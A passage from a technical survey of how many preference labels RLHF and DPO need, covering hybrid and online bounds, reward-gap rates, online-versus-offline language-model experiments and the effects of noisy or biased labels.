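B² · e^(4B) · d · d_hyb / ε²,

where d_hyb is the number of directions in which the offline pairs hardly vary. The paper also gives lower bounds of order d²/ε² for purely offline and purely online learning. With 100 features, 10 of them poorly covered, HPO would need a tenth as many new labels as a bound with d² in place of d · d_hyb. The offline data need not contain any answers that π* favours, as long as they vary along the relevant features.

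This bound can't be right as stated, though. If the offline set has a single pair along each feature, d_hyb is zero once there are enough new labels. The bound then guarantees a perfect policy, which is impossible with a finite number of noisy labels. The proof drops the well-covered directions from a sum, but with the recommended γ each of them still contributes at least a constant, and including them brings the bound back to about d²/ε². A correct version would have to depend on the number of offline labels as well as their spread.

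The idea is reasonable, and a simulation supports it. Bose and colleagues used 500 possible answers, a reward with 100 features and 500 offline pairs from π0. These pairs alone weren't enough for offline methods to find a good policy. Adding them to online exploration gave lower suboptimality than online DPO or an XPO-like method, even with the same total number of labels. The paper has no experiments with language models.

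### Is plain sampling enough?

Advocates of exploration bonuses cite the lower bounds, which show that a model that explores only through its own randomness can miss a good answer for a number of rounds exponential in η. Wu and colleagues reply, in effect, that a KL penalty keeps the best policy within a factor of e^η of π0, so π0 must give some probability to any answer the best policy often gives. In their simulations, greedy sampling also did almost as well as optimism.

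Both arguments use the same exponential, and the value of η largely decides between them. When rewards range from 0 to 1, an answer can make up half of π*'s output only if π0 gives it with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^η):

| η | Rarest answer under π0 that π* can give half the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 1 in 150 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million |
| 100 | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ |

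Fifty thousand comparisons contain 100,000 answers, so plain sampling should produce such an answer at least once if η is no more than about 11. For larger η, it may never produce one. If rewards have a range of B, ηB replaces η. Developers usually set η between 10 and 100, and the low end of that range is roughly where plain sampling stops being reliable in the worst case.

Xie and colleagues say explicitly that they care about large η, where a model can move far from π0 and produce something new. A small η is often enough for a developer who wants a more helpful version of the same model, and the lower bounds hardly matter in that case. The upper bounds of Wang and colleagues also favour greedy sampling at small η and optimism at large η.

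The table describes the worst case, and a capable π0 may be much better. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which pre-trained models produce correct answers at a useful rate over repeated attempts. If good answers make up 1% of π0's output, plain sampling finds them quickly at any η, so a bonus adds little.

A bonus can guide the learner towards untested answers only if labels on some answers narrow down the rewards of others, which is what a small coverability or eluder dimension means. When good answers are both rare and unrelated to anything the learner has seen, bonuses and plain sampling both fail. Bonuses therefore help most when the penalty is weak, π0 rarely gives good answers, and the reward generalizes well.

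Even in that case, the theorems of Foster and colleagues suggest working on sampling rather than on the training loss. A developer can draw many answers to each prompt and send only the most informative pairs to the labellers. Drawing more answers takes more computing time but doesn't necessarily require more labels.

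## Finding only the best answer: faster rates under a reward gap

The label counts so far are for limiting how much value a learned policy loses, but some developers only need to identify the best answer. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a model writes several answers and a reward model picks one, so the reward model only has to rank the best answer first. Enoch Kang proves in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that ordinary methods can learn to do this from about log(1/ε) comparisons if the best answer always beats the rest by at least some fixed amount of reward.

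### Temperature-zero regret

Kang measures the error of an estimated reward r̂ by the average over prompts of

r(x, a*) − r(x, â),

where a* has the highest true reward and â the highest estimated reward among the answers that π0 can give. The name for this is temperature-zero regret, after the sampling setting at which a language model always gives its most probable answer.

The name "temperature-zero regret" is slightly misleading, because a policy's most probable answer also depends on π0. In the running example at η = 1, answer A has the higher reward, but π* gives it only 40% of the time, so at temperature zero π* would answer B. The true reward function still has no temperature-zero regret, because it ranks A first. To get A, a developer has to rank answers by reward or, after DPO, by π/π0.

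Ranking answers requires less information than recovering the policy π*. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, which means a reward gap of 0.41. After 230 comparisons, the learner has at least a 99% chance of ranking A first, but its estimate of the gap is still typically off by 0.13. If π0 gives both answers equally often and η = 5, π* gives A 88% of the time, while the learned policy could easily give it 80% or 94%.

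The figure of 230 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the better answer wins with probability 1/2 + m, the chance that it fails to win most of n comparisons is at most e^(−2m²n). The table shows how many comparisons are needed to bring this bound down to each of three levels.

| Better answer wins | Reward gap | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 230 | 460 | 690 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 920 | 1,840 | 2,760 |
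| 51% | 0.04 | 23,000 | 46,000 | 69,000 |

Becoming more certain which answer is better takes few extra comparisons, but detecting a smaller reward gap takes many more. The 1/ε² rate for plain reward comes from problems in which the gap shrinks along with ε. If the gap is fixed at Δ, a choice between two answers loses either nothing or Δ in reward. Reducing the expected loss to ε then only requires making mistakes rarer, which takes on the order of log(Δ/ε)/Δ² comparisons.

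### The conditions and the results

The theorems assume Bradley–Terry preferences, a reward class that contains the true reward, and two further conditions:

1. The class is compact. A finite list of its members approximates all the others to within any chosen tolerance, and the class contains its own limits.
2. There is a gap Δ > 0 such that, for every reward function in the class and almost every prompt, one answer beats every other answer that π0 can give by at least Δ.

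Offline, with n labelled pairs of π0's answers, the expected temperature-zero regret is at most

2 · Δ_max · N · e^(−cn),

where Δ_max is the largest possible loss on one prompt, N is the length of the approximating list, and c depends on the class but not on n. About (1/c) · log(Δ_max · N/ε) comparisons are therefore enough.

In the online setting, greedy sampling's total temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed constant no matter how long the algorithm runs. Its regret on J, however, can grow as log T. The same holds for online DPO if it solves each fitting problem exactly.

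Bounded regret is unusual. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) notes that a positive gap typically gives bandit algorithms logarithmic regret, and that doing better generally requires some structure that makes the learner explore automatically. Here the KL penalty provides that structure, because it keeps some probability on every answer that π0 can give. The regret measure also helps, because temperature-zero regret counts only the answer the learner would rank first and ignores the random answers it shows to labellers, whereas ordinary bandit regret includes every exploratory choice.

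### Why mistakes become exponentially rare

The proof first shows that two reward functions must have the same top answer if they differ by less than Δ/2 on every answer. The top answer leads the others by at least Δ, and changing each reward by less than Δ/2 shrinks that lead by less than Δ. Because the class is compact, it contains only finitely many rules for choosing the top answer. Any candidate's regret is therefore either zero or at least some fixed positive amount.

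Maximum likelihood minimizes a loss, the average of −log(predicted probability of the label) over pairs of π0's answers. The true reward has the lowest expected loss. Any candidate with an equally low expected loss would predict every preference correctly and so rank the right answer first. By compactness, there is a γ > 0 such that every candidate with positive regret has an expected loss at least γ above the minimum.

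Maximum likelihood can then choose such a candidate only if the sampled labels misstate some candidate's loss by at least γ/2. Hoeffding's inequality makes this exponentially unlikely, with

c = γ² / (128 · (log 2 + 2B)²),

where rewards lie between −B and B after subtracting their average under π0.

Compactness guarantees that γ is positive but doesn't determine its size, which is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose π0 gives two answers equally often, and the learner knows that one of them wins 60% of the time, but not which. Half of all pairs then compare an answer with itself, and γ is about 0.04. To bring the chance of a mistake down to 1%, the theorem requires about 563,000 labels, while a direct calculation gives about 460, of which half are useful.

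An appendix to the paper has a much sharper argument for finite classes, and this argument also covers general preferences. It uses the ratio of the probability that a wrong candidate assigns to the labels so far to the probability that the true candidate assigns to them. The expected square root of this ratio shrinks by a constant factor with each label. For the two-answer example, this gives 456 labels.

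### A gap for every candidate

The gap condition applies to every reward function the learner considers, which is much more restrictive than requiring a gap in the true reward alone. Suppose one setting of a reward model's weights ranks A first and another ranks B first. Changing the weights gradually from one setting to the other produces a tie along the way, so a class with a gap can't contain all the settings in between. Kang shows that linear and neural reward models with bounded weights can satisfy the compactness condition. But if their weights can vary continuously over the whole permitted range, they satisfy the gap condition only when every setting ranks the same answer first, so there is nothing to learn about which answer is best.

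The proof seems to require the gap only in the true reward. Any candidate within Δ/2 of the true reward still ranks the best answer first, and by compactness, all candidates further away have at least a fixed positive excess loss. The exponential rate should therefore still hold for ordinary reward models, with different constants.

An earlier result already worked this way. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, studied rewards built from known features and assumed only that the true reward has a unique best answer for each prompt. Their method turns observed win rates into reward differences and combines them with weights that minimize the variance. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C can thus help to rank A against C. Once n is large enough, its expected regret is at most e^(−n/H), apart from a constant in the exponent.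 The hardness H is the largest value, over prompts and inferior answers, of

(a measure of the variance in the estimated gap) / (gap)².

A matching lower bound shows that, in general, no method can improve the dependence on H. The result is more informative than Kang's for linear rewards because H accounts for how both poor coverage and small gaps increase the number of labels. If the gaps can be arbitrarily small, Chen and Tan guarantee only the usual 1/√n rate.

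### Why the offline constant is cleaner

In Kang's proof, γ measures excess loss on pairs of answers sampled from π0. Offline data have exactly this distribution, so the proof can use γ directly. Online, both answers come from the current policy, which may rarely produce the informative pairs, so the proof has to account for this.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's probability of giving any answer is at least e^(−η) times that under π0, so for any pair of answers it is at least e^(−2η) times that under π0. This reduces γ by a factor of up to e^(2η). The label count depends on 1/γ², so it grows by a factor of up to e^(4η), which is about 55 at η = 1 and 485 million at η = 5. The paper's constants are larger because it uses a looser limit on the probability ratios. The likelihood-ratio argument lowers the label-count factor from e^(4η) to e^(2η).

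Online data can be better even when the online bound is worse. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time but π0 gives A only 1% of the time. About 2% of offline pairs then compare A with B, so collecting 230 such comparisons takes about 11,600 labels. At η = 5, π* gives A 7% of the time, and 13% of its pairs compare the two answers. An online learner whose policy is already close to π* therefore needs only about 1,700 labels to collect the same number of comparisons. The offline bound looks simpler partly because γ includes the effect of coverage, shrinking as π0 gives A less often.

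### The simulation

Kang tested both settings on a problem with six possible answers and a reward that depends on 25 unknown parameters. The online test used η values of 1, 2 and 3, with 50 runs of 200 rounds each. Temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero well before round 100, and total regret levelled off.

In the offline setting, Kang averaged the regret over 200 datasets and fitted two curves to the results between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. On a logarithmic scale, an exponential curve explained 87.5% of the variation and a curve proportional to 1/n explained 65.6%. The exponential has two adjustable parameters and the other curve has only one, which gives the exponential an advantage in fitting the data. The fitted regret was already only about 0.0001 at 100 comparisons, so the two curves describe only a few remaining mistakes.

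Kang chose the problem by having a program generate random problems until it found one whose best answer led by at least 0.2 on each of 20,000 prompts. The first 46 failed, and the 47th had a smallest lead of 0.27 and an average lead of 1.9. Its reward changes smoothly with the prompt, so if different prompts had different best answers, some of the 20,000 would very probably be close to a tie. One answer is therefore almost certainly best for every prompt, which makes the task unusually easy. The fitted class also violates the gap condition, as Kang acknowledges, because it includes a reward function that gives all six answers the same reward.

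### Near-ties in language

For text, the condition looks implausible at first sight. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so the alternatives to the best answer include the same answer with one word replaced by a synonym. If that changes the reward by 0.01, the better version wins 50.25% of comparisons, and the Hoeffding bound requires about 368,000 comparisons to reduce the chance of picking the wrong version to 1%.

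Kang replies that answers are discrete sequences rather than points on a continuum, and that the condition should be read as separation among supported candidate answers. The gap is then a difference that people can reliably notice. Kang later adds that annotators often disagree about close pairs, so treating imperceptible differences in quality as no difference is natural.

Discreteness alone doesn't help much, since gaps can still be tiny. Merging answers that people can't tell apart is more promising, but it may not create clear gaps when quality varies gradually. People may be unable to tell A from B or B from C and still see that A is better than C, so no grouping puts a clear gap between every two groups. A developer could instead accept any answer within Δ of the best. This would take about 1/Δ² comparisons per pair, times a logarithmic factor that depends on the allowed chance of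 failure. But the chosen answer could still be worse than the best by up to Δ, so guaranteeing a loss below ε requires setting Δ to ε, which brings back the 1/ε² rate.

Exact ties are less of a problem than slight differences in quality. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". These prompts violate the gap condition, but choosing red over green loses no reward.

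The author's reading is most plausible for best-of-n sampling, where the candidates are a short list, but even there many prompts have no clear winner. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs and picked the best of the four 31.6% of the time, against 25% for random choice. Many of these ties came from GPT-5's coarse scoring, since only 16% of pairs tied in the reference scores. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, ties became rare, but its accuracy ranged from 66% for small differences in quality to 94% for large ones.

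Comparisons between whole models show a similar spread. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that in 17.6% of Chatbot Arena's well-sampled model pairs, the better model won at most 60% of decisive votes. These win rates average over many prompts, so they only roughly indicate the gap between two answers to one prompt.

A weaker condition allows near-ties on some prompts. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume that the share of prompts where the best answer beats a given rival with probability below 1/2 + t is at most proportional to t^(α/(1−α)). A larger α means fewer near-ties. If the reward model's mean squared error falls as 1/n, their bound on the regret of the top-ranked answer falls as n^(−1/(3−2α)). With α = 0.75, halving t divides the permitted share of near-ties by eight, and the number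 of labels needed for regret ε grows as 1/ε^1.5. As α approaches 1, this rate approaches 1/ε. The bound never reaches log(1/ε), because it uses only the average squared error and not the exponentially small chance of a large error.

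## Language-model experiments: online and offline data compared

Theory can't settle how many labels online data saves for a real language model, and few experiments have measured it directly. In an early experiment, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers compare new answers from the best model they could train, and added the results to their existing comparisons. They then retrained the reward model and the policy, and repeated the cycle about once a week. To keep the answers varied, they collected them from several versions of the model at once.

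Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to one trained on the original data, but the new model also had about 20% more data and better training settings. A controlled test removed both differences. One 52-billion-parameter model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other was trained on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among answers from early models, answers that a reward model had picked from several candidates, and answers from the online models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

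This is good evidence that the same number of human labels is more useful when some of them are on better answers. It doesn't show how many of the original comparisons would be needed to match the mixture's performance, and selection by the reward model may explain part of the gain. Better answers are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of judgements correctly on early models' answers, but only 67% on the online models' answers.

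Most later experiments use models as labellers, and in many of them the online method gets no new evidence about what people prefer.

### Fresh answers without new evidence

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to stand in for people and used it to relabel four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online method used the same labels to train a preference model of the same size, then used that model to judge new answers from the policy. Both methods used IPO, a variant of DPO that pushes the gap between the two answers' log-ratios towards a fixed value.

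At the same KL divergence from π0, the online policies generally won more comparisons, as judged by the golden model. Their peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, though only slightly for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap, since Tang and colleagues tried many settings for it and only one for the online method.

They then tested five possible explanations, starting with coverage. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained an offline model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. After shuffling, the offline model did little better than before, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the latest policy.

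The second explanation was that the offline answers were too poor. Tang and colleagues drew new pairs from a fully trained online policy, had the golden model label them, and trained an offline model on the result. This model was only slightly better than π0, possibly because comparing two excellent answers doesn't teach a model that its own usual answers are worse. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model, which is also true of the pairs in greedy sampling.

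Third, the preference model might be better than an offline policy at identifying the preferred answer. It was, but a policy's accuracy at this task didn't predict the quality of its own answers. Online policies wrote better answers than offline policies, even though they identified the preferred answer in the original dataset less than half the time, compared with 60–70% for offline policies.

In the fourth test, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the preferred answer. The online advantage remained on two of three tasks, but this time training on shuffled online data matched online training, as the coverage explanation predicts. They also tried larger policies, of 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly with size, while the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed much faster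 on two of three tasks.

Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is essential. Their results support this for small models trained with IPO. But coverage explained more of the gap as the models grew, so the results are weaker evidence against the coverage explanation than the first test suggests. The first test also doesn't contradict the coverage theorems, which assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of its loss. The order of the data can't change where that minimum is, so if shuffling hurts, the cause must be how gradient descent processes the data, which the theorems leave out.

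### Judging answers and producing them

The result is still puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it learned from. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that reward-model RLHF and DPO produce the same policy from any finite set of labels, however poor its coverage, under three conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to represent exactly the same reward functions, both methods must solve their optimization problems exactly, and the policy class must contain the solution.

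In experiments with Pythia models trained to summarize Reddit posts, online DPO won clearly more often than offline DPO, with GPT-4o as the final judge. Both versions relied on the same existing set of human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on those comparisons, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The optimizer, its settings and the number of training steps were the same for both. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

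Several explanations failed to account for this gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, though it should have helped further if extra pairs merely made optimization easier. Online DPO also improved the offline model when all the original answers came from one narrow source. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to DPO's weaker control over drift from π0, but both versions here used the same form of regularization.

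Swamy and colleagues propose that judging an answer is simpler than producing one. This is roughly like a maze, where checking a route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy has to choose each token based on how good the rest of the answer can become. If the reward is simple, it takes fewer labels to learn. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while direct fitting has to search among all policies.

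Shi and colleagues built this same advantage into their artificial task, where the reward depended on only a few features. The evidence for it in real summaries is indirect. Reward models predicted held-out human judgements more accurately than DPO policies trained from the same starting point on the same data. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries almost as well as larger reward models did.

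The hypothesis predicts that the online advantage should vanish when producing an answer is no harder than judging it. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They asked for summaries of only two words, with GPT-4o supplying the labels. Online DPO then improved the win rate by only about one percentage point.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a human-written reference summary appear, in order, in the generated one. To judge well, a reward model would have to know the reference summaries, and a model that knew them could simply write them out. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly.

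Both results fit the prediction, but another explanation is possible. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement, and a reward model without access to the reference summaries will predict ROUGE-L poorly. Fresh answers might therefore help whenever the reward model is accurate, regardless of how hard it is to judge an answer compared with producing one.

When Swamy and colleagues varied the number of human comparisons, online DPO's win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points above offline DPO's. They hypothesize that the gap should eventually close, because enough labels would determine the policy directly, but the dataset was apparently too small to reach that point. Converting the gap into a number of labels requires knowing how quickly offline training improves with more labels. If it improves slowly, it could need a great many more to gain 10 points.

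### How often to refresh the answers

People label answers in batches, so it matters how far the model that generated the answers can lag behind the model being trained. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They kept the generating model fixed for a set number of training steps, then gave it the latest weights. For mathematics, a program checked each answer against a known solution. For general chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Athene scored answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

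The table shows the percentage of Math500 problems solved correctly and scores on two automated chat tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard. GRPO is an online reinforcement-learning method that rewards each answer relative to the average of a group of answers to the same prompt.

| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
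| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, refreshed every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing every step, given standard errors above one point. This agrees with the two-stage theorem, in which a single refresh provides most of the benefit, and with Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling is harmless. In chat, refreshing every 10 steps was enough on AlpacaEval but lowered the Arena-Hard score by about seven points. Refreshing every 100 steps made chat training unstable. With only 1,000 prompts, 100 steps is about three passes through the data, so the right interval probably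 depends on the size of the prompt set as well as the number of steps.

The mathematics runs are closer to strictly online learning because a program labels each new answer, almost always correctly, while the chat runs rely on a fixed reward model. Neither set of runs has a budget of human labels, so the experiment shows how stale the answers can be but not how many human labels fresh answers save. In some runs the reference policy was updated along with the generator, whereas the theorems keep the reference policy π0 fixed. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed in mathematics, the answers were more likely to become extremely short and performance fell.

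Online alignment works when labels are collected in batches, which helps with human labelling because a developer can generate and label a whole batch in parallel before updating the model.

### Measured and projected savings

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured savings in labels directly. They trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human judgements, simulated the human labeller. It converted its scores into Bradley–Terry probabilities and sampled each label from them, so the labels were as noisy as the theorems assume. Every new comparison counted towards the label budget, so this is online learning in the strict sense.

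They compared four methods:

- **Offline:** All the answers come from the starting model.
- **Periodic:** The answers come from the latest model, which is retrained from scratch on all the data after every 25,600 labels.
- **Online:** The reward model and the policy are both updated after every 64 labels.
- **Online with exploration:** For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, and the learner sends the labeller the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict.

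To find that pair, the last method adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicts the labeller's choice. The learner picks the pair on which the networks' predictions differ most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have been useless, so the learner chose "positive" and "Neutral" instead.

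With exploration, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. This tenfold saving was measured, and the comparison is fairer than Kim and colleagues' summarization test, which gave the two methods different label budgets.

Fresher answers account for only part of the saving. The online methods also add a small positive constant to the signal that raises or lowers an answer's probability. Without it, performance collapsed after some number of batches unless Asghari and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which also lowered the final result. They don't fully explain why the constant helps. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so the two signals would otherwise cancel, and the constant pushes both answers' probabilities up slightly. This may counteract the tendency of preference training to make all the sampled answers less likely. The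 online methods also train the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, while the offline method uses random pairs.

Exploration improved on plain online training. Its design is close to the one supported by Foster and colleagues' theorems, which is to generate many answers and label only informative pairs. Chen and colleagues instead added their exploration bonus to the training loss and got much smaller gains, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show which approach is better. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, but the best result this way was only modestly better than offline training. This fits the idea that a separate reward model is easier to learn.

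The paper's larger claim is a thousandfold saving, with one million online labels matching one billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

choosing a and b separately for each method. The offline curve has to extend 5,000 times beyond the largest dataset. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison. If offline training levels off earlier, no number of labels would match the online result, and if online training levels off, the saving could be much smaller.

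The two quoted savings imply that the number of offline labels grows as roughly the 2.2nd power of the number of online labels. The near-linear theorems instead imply that, with π0 and η fixed, both counts grow as 1/ε, so the saving should level off at a factor such as C*. But Asghari and colleagues penalize drift from a moving average of recent policies, not from π0, so the policy can keep moving away from π0, and π0's answers become less and less informative about it. A growing saving is plausible under those conditions, although this argument doesn't support any particular figure.

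The same simulated labeller also judged the final models on 1,000 new prompts, so the tenfold saving in labels applies to matching that labeller's preferences. Asghari and colleagues hope that the labeller, being much larger than Gemma, is complex enough for the results to carry over to people, but only a test with human labels can confirm this.

Choosing which prompts to label can also reduce computation. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DOTA, which selects prompts before the model generates most of its answers. DOTA uses the relative likelihood of two answers under the current policy to estimate how much each prompt would change the model, then generates new answers only for the promising prompts. On two Qwen 3 models and Llama 3 8B, it cut computation by a factor of three without reducing performance on 13 tasks.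 A reward model supplied the labels, so DOTA saved computing time rather than human judgements.

*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes MPG-DPO, a method that aims to save human judgements. It uses automatic scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. The method skips pairs where a user's earlier choices already imply which answer would win, and queries the user only about pairs that involve an unresolved trade-off. It outperformed other methods with the same number of queries.

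### When other models' answers work better

A weak starting model can learn more from a stronger model's answers than from its own. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compares training Mistral-Base, a lightly trained 7-billion-parameter model, on pairs of its own answers with training it on pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In both cases, the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and worst answers to form the pairs. Training on Qwen's answers gave a significantly higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which had already been trained more thoroughly, did better with their own answers.

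Sun and colleagues found a similar reversal between Zephyr and Llama 3. The weaker model's poor coverage of good answers may explain this reversal too.

Tang and colleagues' second test seems to contradict this, because answers from a much better policy hardly helped their offline model. The small difference in quality between two answers from the same policy doesn't fully explain this, since pairing answers from an early and a late version of that policy didn't work well either. Their policy had about a tenth as many parameters as Mistral-Base and used a different loss. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but no experiment has separated them.

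*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) combines equal amounts of data from the starting model's answers and an existing dataset, and reports better alignment than with the same total amount from either source alone. The "on-policy" answers come from the model before preference training, so the result doesn't show whether repeatedly refreshing the data helps. But like the mixture of Bai and colleagues, it suggests that a developer should keep older comparisons from other sources when adding new ones.

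### Random, corrupted and biased labels

The experiments with simulated labellers assume that the labels express the preferences that matter. Real labels can be wrong in several ways, and the harm depends on the type of error.

Random mistakes are the easiest to overcome. Some privacy schemes introduce them deliberately by flipping each label with a known probability before the developer sees it, so that no single label reveals what a person chose. Suppose each label survives unchanged with probability q. If people prefer A to B with probability p, the developer sees A win with probability

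1/2 + (2q − 1) · (p − 1/2).

The advantage of the better answer is multiplied by 2q − 1, so by the coin-flip argument the learner needs 1/(2q − 1)² times as many labels. With q = 0.75, a 60% preference looks like a 55% preference, and identifying the better answer with 99% confidence takes 920 comparisons instead of 230. The learner needs 1.6 times as many labels at q = 0.9 and 25 times as many at q = 0.6.

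Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, prove that the same factor, 1/(2q − 1)², applies to the KL-regularized objective. With pessimism and data that cover π*, the number of offline labels needed still grows as 1/ε, multiplied by this factor, and they prove a matching lower bound. An optimistic online method still has logarithmic regret, with the same extra factor when q is close to one half. Random errors therefore increase the number of labels needed, but that number still grows nearly linearly in 1/ε. The learner has to know q, which is easy for deliberate flips but harder for careless labellers.

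Corruption is worse, because more labels don't remove its effect. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, assume that a fraction α of the labels come from an arbitrary source, such as an attacker. For a variant of χPO, they show that the loss in plain reward after n offline labels is at most of order

κ · ( c · √(log|Π|/n) + α ), with c = 1/(2q − 1).

Here κ measures how well the data cover the best policy, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Only the first term shrinks as labels accumulate. The second term was √α in earlier work, so for α = 0.01 the new analysis lowers it from 0.1 to 0.01. Without privacy flips, c = 1, and the two terms are equal after log|Π|/α² labels, after which further labels can at most halve the bound.

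If an attacker changes the labels after the privacy flips rather than before them, the last term becomes c · α, because correcting for the flips also magnifies the attacker's changes. At q = 0.75, this doubles the term. Weng and colleagues prove similar bounds for an online method based on XPO, with coverability in place of κ. Online exploration can therefore reduce the dependence on the original data's coverage, but the term for corrupted labels remains.

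A biased judge creates a similar problem even when it is perfectly consistent, because the model converges to the Gibbs policy of the judge's reward as the number of labels grows. Suppose people like a long and a short answer equally, π0 gives both equally often, and the judge rates the long one 0.3 too high. At η = 1, the trained model gives the long answer 57% of the time and loses 0.011 in J. At η = 10, it gives the long answer 95% of the time and loses 0.05.

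Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment shows signs of this. Answers grew longer during training because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, so they adjusted for length when choosing which version of the model to keep. Online training on chat also reduced the model's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Tang and colleagues' policies first improved and then got worse, as scored by the golden model, while the learned preference model became less accurate at judging their answers. Fresh labels from the golden model could have corrected some of the errors that the learned model's labels repeated.

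Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose allowing for bias during training. They assume that the judge's probability of preferring one answer differs from the ideal probability by at most ρ on every pair, and minimize the DPO loss for the worst case within that range. If z is the difference in implied reward between two answers, changing the preference probability by ρ can raise the expected loss by at most ρ · |z|. The worst-case objective is therefore exactly the original loss plus

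ρ · E[|z|],

averaged over pairs from the current policy. The extra term discourages the model from implying large differences in reward, which makes it rely less on the judge.

Their label count is of order 1/ε², but ε has a different meaning here. It measures how close the algorithm is to a point where small changes in the parameters no longer help, which may be far from the best policy. The theorem also requires ρ to be smaller than the judge's lowest probability of preferring any answer. With rewards that range over 5, that probability could be as low as 0.7%, far less than the bias a developer would realistically worry about. Choosing ρ also requires estimating how far the judge departs from people's preferences, which takes some human labels.
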